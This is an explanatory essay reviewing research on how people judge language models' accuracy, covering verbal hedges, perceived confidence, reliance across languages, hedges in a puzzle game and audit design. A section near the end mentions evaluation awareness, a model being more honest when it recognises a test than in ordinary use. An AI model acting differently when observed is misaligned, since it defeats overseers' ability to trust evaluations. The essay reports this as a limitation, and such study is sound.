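*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, measured how well people can tell when a model is right. According to the researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), 301 participants in the United States read a model's answers to sets of 40 questions, ranging from school to professional level, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. When they read the model's normal explanations, they consistently overestimated its accuracy, and the explanations did not help them judge which answers were right.

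The researchers then changed the wording of the answers to match the model's internal confidence. Low-confidence answers began "I am not sure", medium-confidence answers "I am somewhat sure" and high-confidence answers "I am sure". Participants adjusted their estimates accordingly, becoming better calibrated about the model's accuracy and better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Participants also trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A developer who added suitable hedges could therefore lose some of the benefit if the model wrote longer explanations when unsure.

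People infer a system's confidence from its behaviour as well as its words. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) studied this in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, running seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each after publishing their analysis plans. In the first, participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident each seemed in every choice. The researchers generated the choices and response times for both in the same way, so the robot behaved no differently from the person.

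Participants nevertheless thought the robot was more confident. The same happened when the researchers called it a "computer algorithm" and when the task was a general knowledge quiz. The difference was smaller when the task was categorising emotions. People are usually more confident when they are more likely to be right, so someone who thinks a machine is more capable may also assume it is more confident. In the last experiment, changing what participants believed about the agents' abilities changed how confident the agents seemed, which supports this explanation.

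HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports that participants also thought agents were more confident when they answered quickly or the decision looked easy. Speed is a reasonable clue with people, who tend to hesitate when they are unsure. A chatbot's speed also depends on the size of the model, the reasoning setting and server load, so a small, fast model could seem surer than a slower, more accurate one. The experiments did not test this with chatbots.

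### The same doubt in different languages

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages. Examples in the prompt led the models to express confidence or doubt in each answer.

In a second experiment, bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions with only the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. The table combines results from both experiments for GPT-4o in the four languages they share.

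| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| How often people relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Estimated chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and a person relies on it | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row is the product of the other two. This assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, which is reasonable when they have seen only the beginning of a reply. The products are rough estimates because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. Relying on two thirds of strongly worded English answers may be sensible if 89% of them are right and looking things up takes time.

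Models hedged more in Japanese than in the other languages, but participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Participants may have been right to give those hedges less weight, because Japanese speakers often use expressions such as "I think" and "maybe" by convention, and GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when its wording was strong.

Rathi and colleagues also report that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. A chatbot can therefore mislead its users just by stating a guess plainly, and models seldom hedge unless prompted to.

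### Hedges on the wrong answers

The hedges in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment helped because the model's internal confidence contained information about which answers were wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when the model's confidence is much less informative. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 chooses one from 24, many of them alike. The person knows the target pattern but can't see the pieces or the model's board, so they have to judge each move by the model's message.

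The researchers showed 210 adults in the United Kingdom recorded moves, about 36% of which were right. Participants chose whether to accept each move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Each participant saw one of five versions. The last column of the table is calculated from the acceptance rates and the model's accuracy.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Share of accepted moves that were right |
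|---|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79% | 78% | 37% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 44% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 54% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 41% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 55% |

With the original message, participants accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without making the model sound less confident. The description expressed no doubt, but it was still useful to participants, who could check it against what the person in the game had asked for.

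In the third version, the researchers used the correct answers to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Participants accepted 34% of the hedged wrong moves, compared with 59% of the same moves without hedges. These participants did about as well as those who could see the board. No deployed model could place hedges this way, because doing so requires knowing which answers are wrong.

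In the fourth version, GPT-4.1 gave a probability that each piece was the intended one, and the researchers added the same hedge whenever these probabilities were spread widely enough. The hedge appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. Placing the hedges at random would have worked almost as well.

Acceptance of the 13 right moves fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves fell from 57% to 41% when they came with a hedge, and rose from 56% to 62% when they didn't. Participants may have taken the lack of a hedge as a sign that the model was sure. If so, the effect isn't consistent, because acceptance of the remaining wrong moves fell in the version with perfectly placed hedges.

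Poelitz and colleagues conclude that a model's own hedges can do more harm than good. The large fall on right moves supports this, but it rests on only 13 moves, and the researchers did not test it for statistical significance. Overall, participants' decisions with these hedges were clearly worse than with the perfectly placed hedges, but did not differ significantly from their decisions with the description alone. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that badly placed hedges don't help, and weaker evidence that they do harm.

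The experiment with people was also a severe test of the model, because it used moves on which GPT-4.1's reported probabilities were no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones (AUROC 0.5). Over all 554 of the model's moves, the AUROC was 0.65. A model with a more informative confidence signal might help its users, as the one in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment did.

In replays of the game with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, all three models reported more uncertainty when the instructions were vague. The signal was weakest when the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, because errors became much more common but the reported uncertainty hardly rose. The models often gave their highest probability to one of the similar pieces, with nearly the same confidence. A hedge based on such a signal can warn that an instruction was unclear, but it will often miss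 cases where the model has mistaken one object for another.

Asking for clarification may be more useful than hedging, because the answer can settle the doubt. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were fairly well placed, since it asked on 22% of the turns where the recorded move was wrong and 11% of those where it was right. When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions of the pieces, GPT-5 asked more often overall, but no longer significantly more often on the difficult turns than on the others.

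Earlier experiments on expressed doubt gave mixed results. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less confident in a model and less likely to agree with it. Their answers became more accurate, although they still accepted some of the model's wrong answers. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing a system's confidence made people more likely to accept its high-confidence recommendations but did not improve their decisions. People struggled with the same cases as the system, so knowing that it was unsure did not help them find a better answer.

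### Finding causes outside the laboratory

A system card compares finished models, so it can't show which change in training reduced false claims. OpenAI says it made improvements at many stages, from the mix of training text to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. It also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as a limitation of its alignment results. A model may be more honest when it recognises a test than in ordinary use.

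Testing a model on errors that users have flagged can introduce another bias. Suppose an old and a new model each get 10% of questions wrong, but different ones. If users flag the old model's errors and the developer builds a test from them, the old model will do much worse on the test, even though the two are equally accurate. OpenAI took its conversations from users of earlier models. If many of those conversations came from Sol, the comparison would be biased against Sol.

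Audits test the products people use, but an auditor can rarely tell why an answer changed. The cause may be the random choice of tokens, new search results or an update to the model. Asking the same question 20 times within an hour, as well as once a day for ten weeks, would help to separate these causes. If the answers varied as much within the hour as over the ten weeks, an update would not be needed to explain the variation.

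According to TechRound, Which? found that 51% of British adults use AI to search for information online. Nearly half of these users trust the answers to a great or reasonable extent, as do 65% of frequent users. Cause and effect are unclear, because using a chatbot often may increase people's trust in it, but people who already trust it may also use it more.

Randomly assigning people to different wordings can show that the wording changed their judgements. Poelitz and colleagues could show this for their hedges, but their participants judged recorded moves, their choices had no effect on the game, and the typical session lasted 24 minutes. According to their summary, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that a system's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might therefore learn to ignore its hedges,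 or learn which ones to take seriously.

To test whether hedges based on a model's measured confidence help users judge its answers, a developer could show such hedges to a random group of consenting users and follow the group for several weeks. The trial would have to record both the right answers that users rejected and the wrong ones they accepted.
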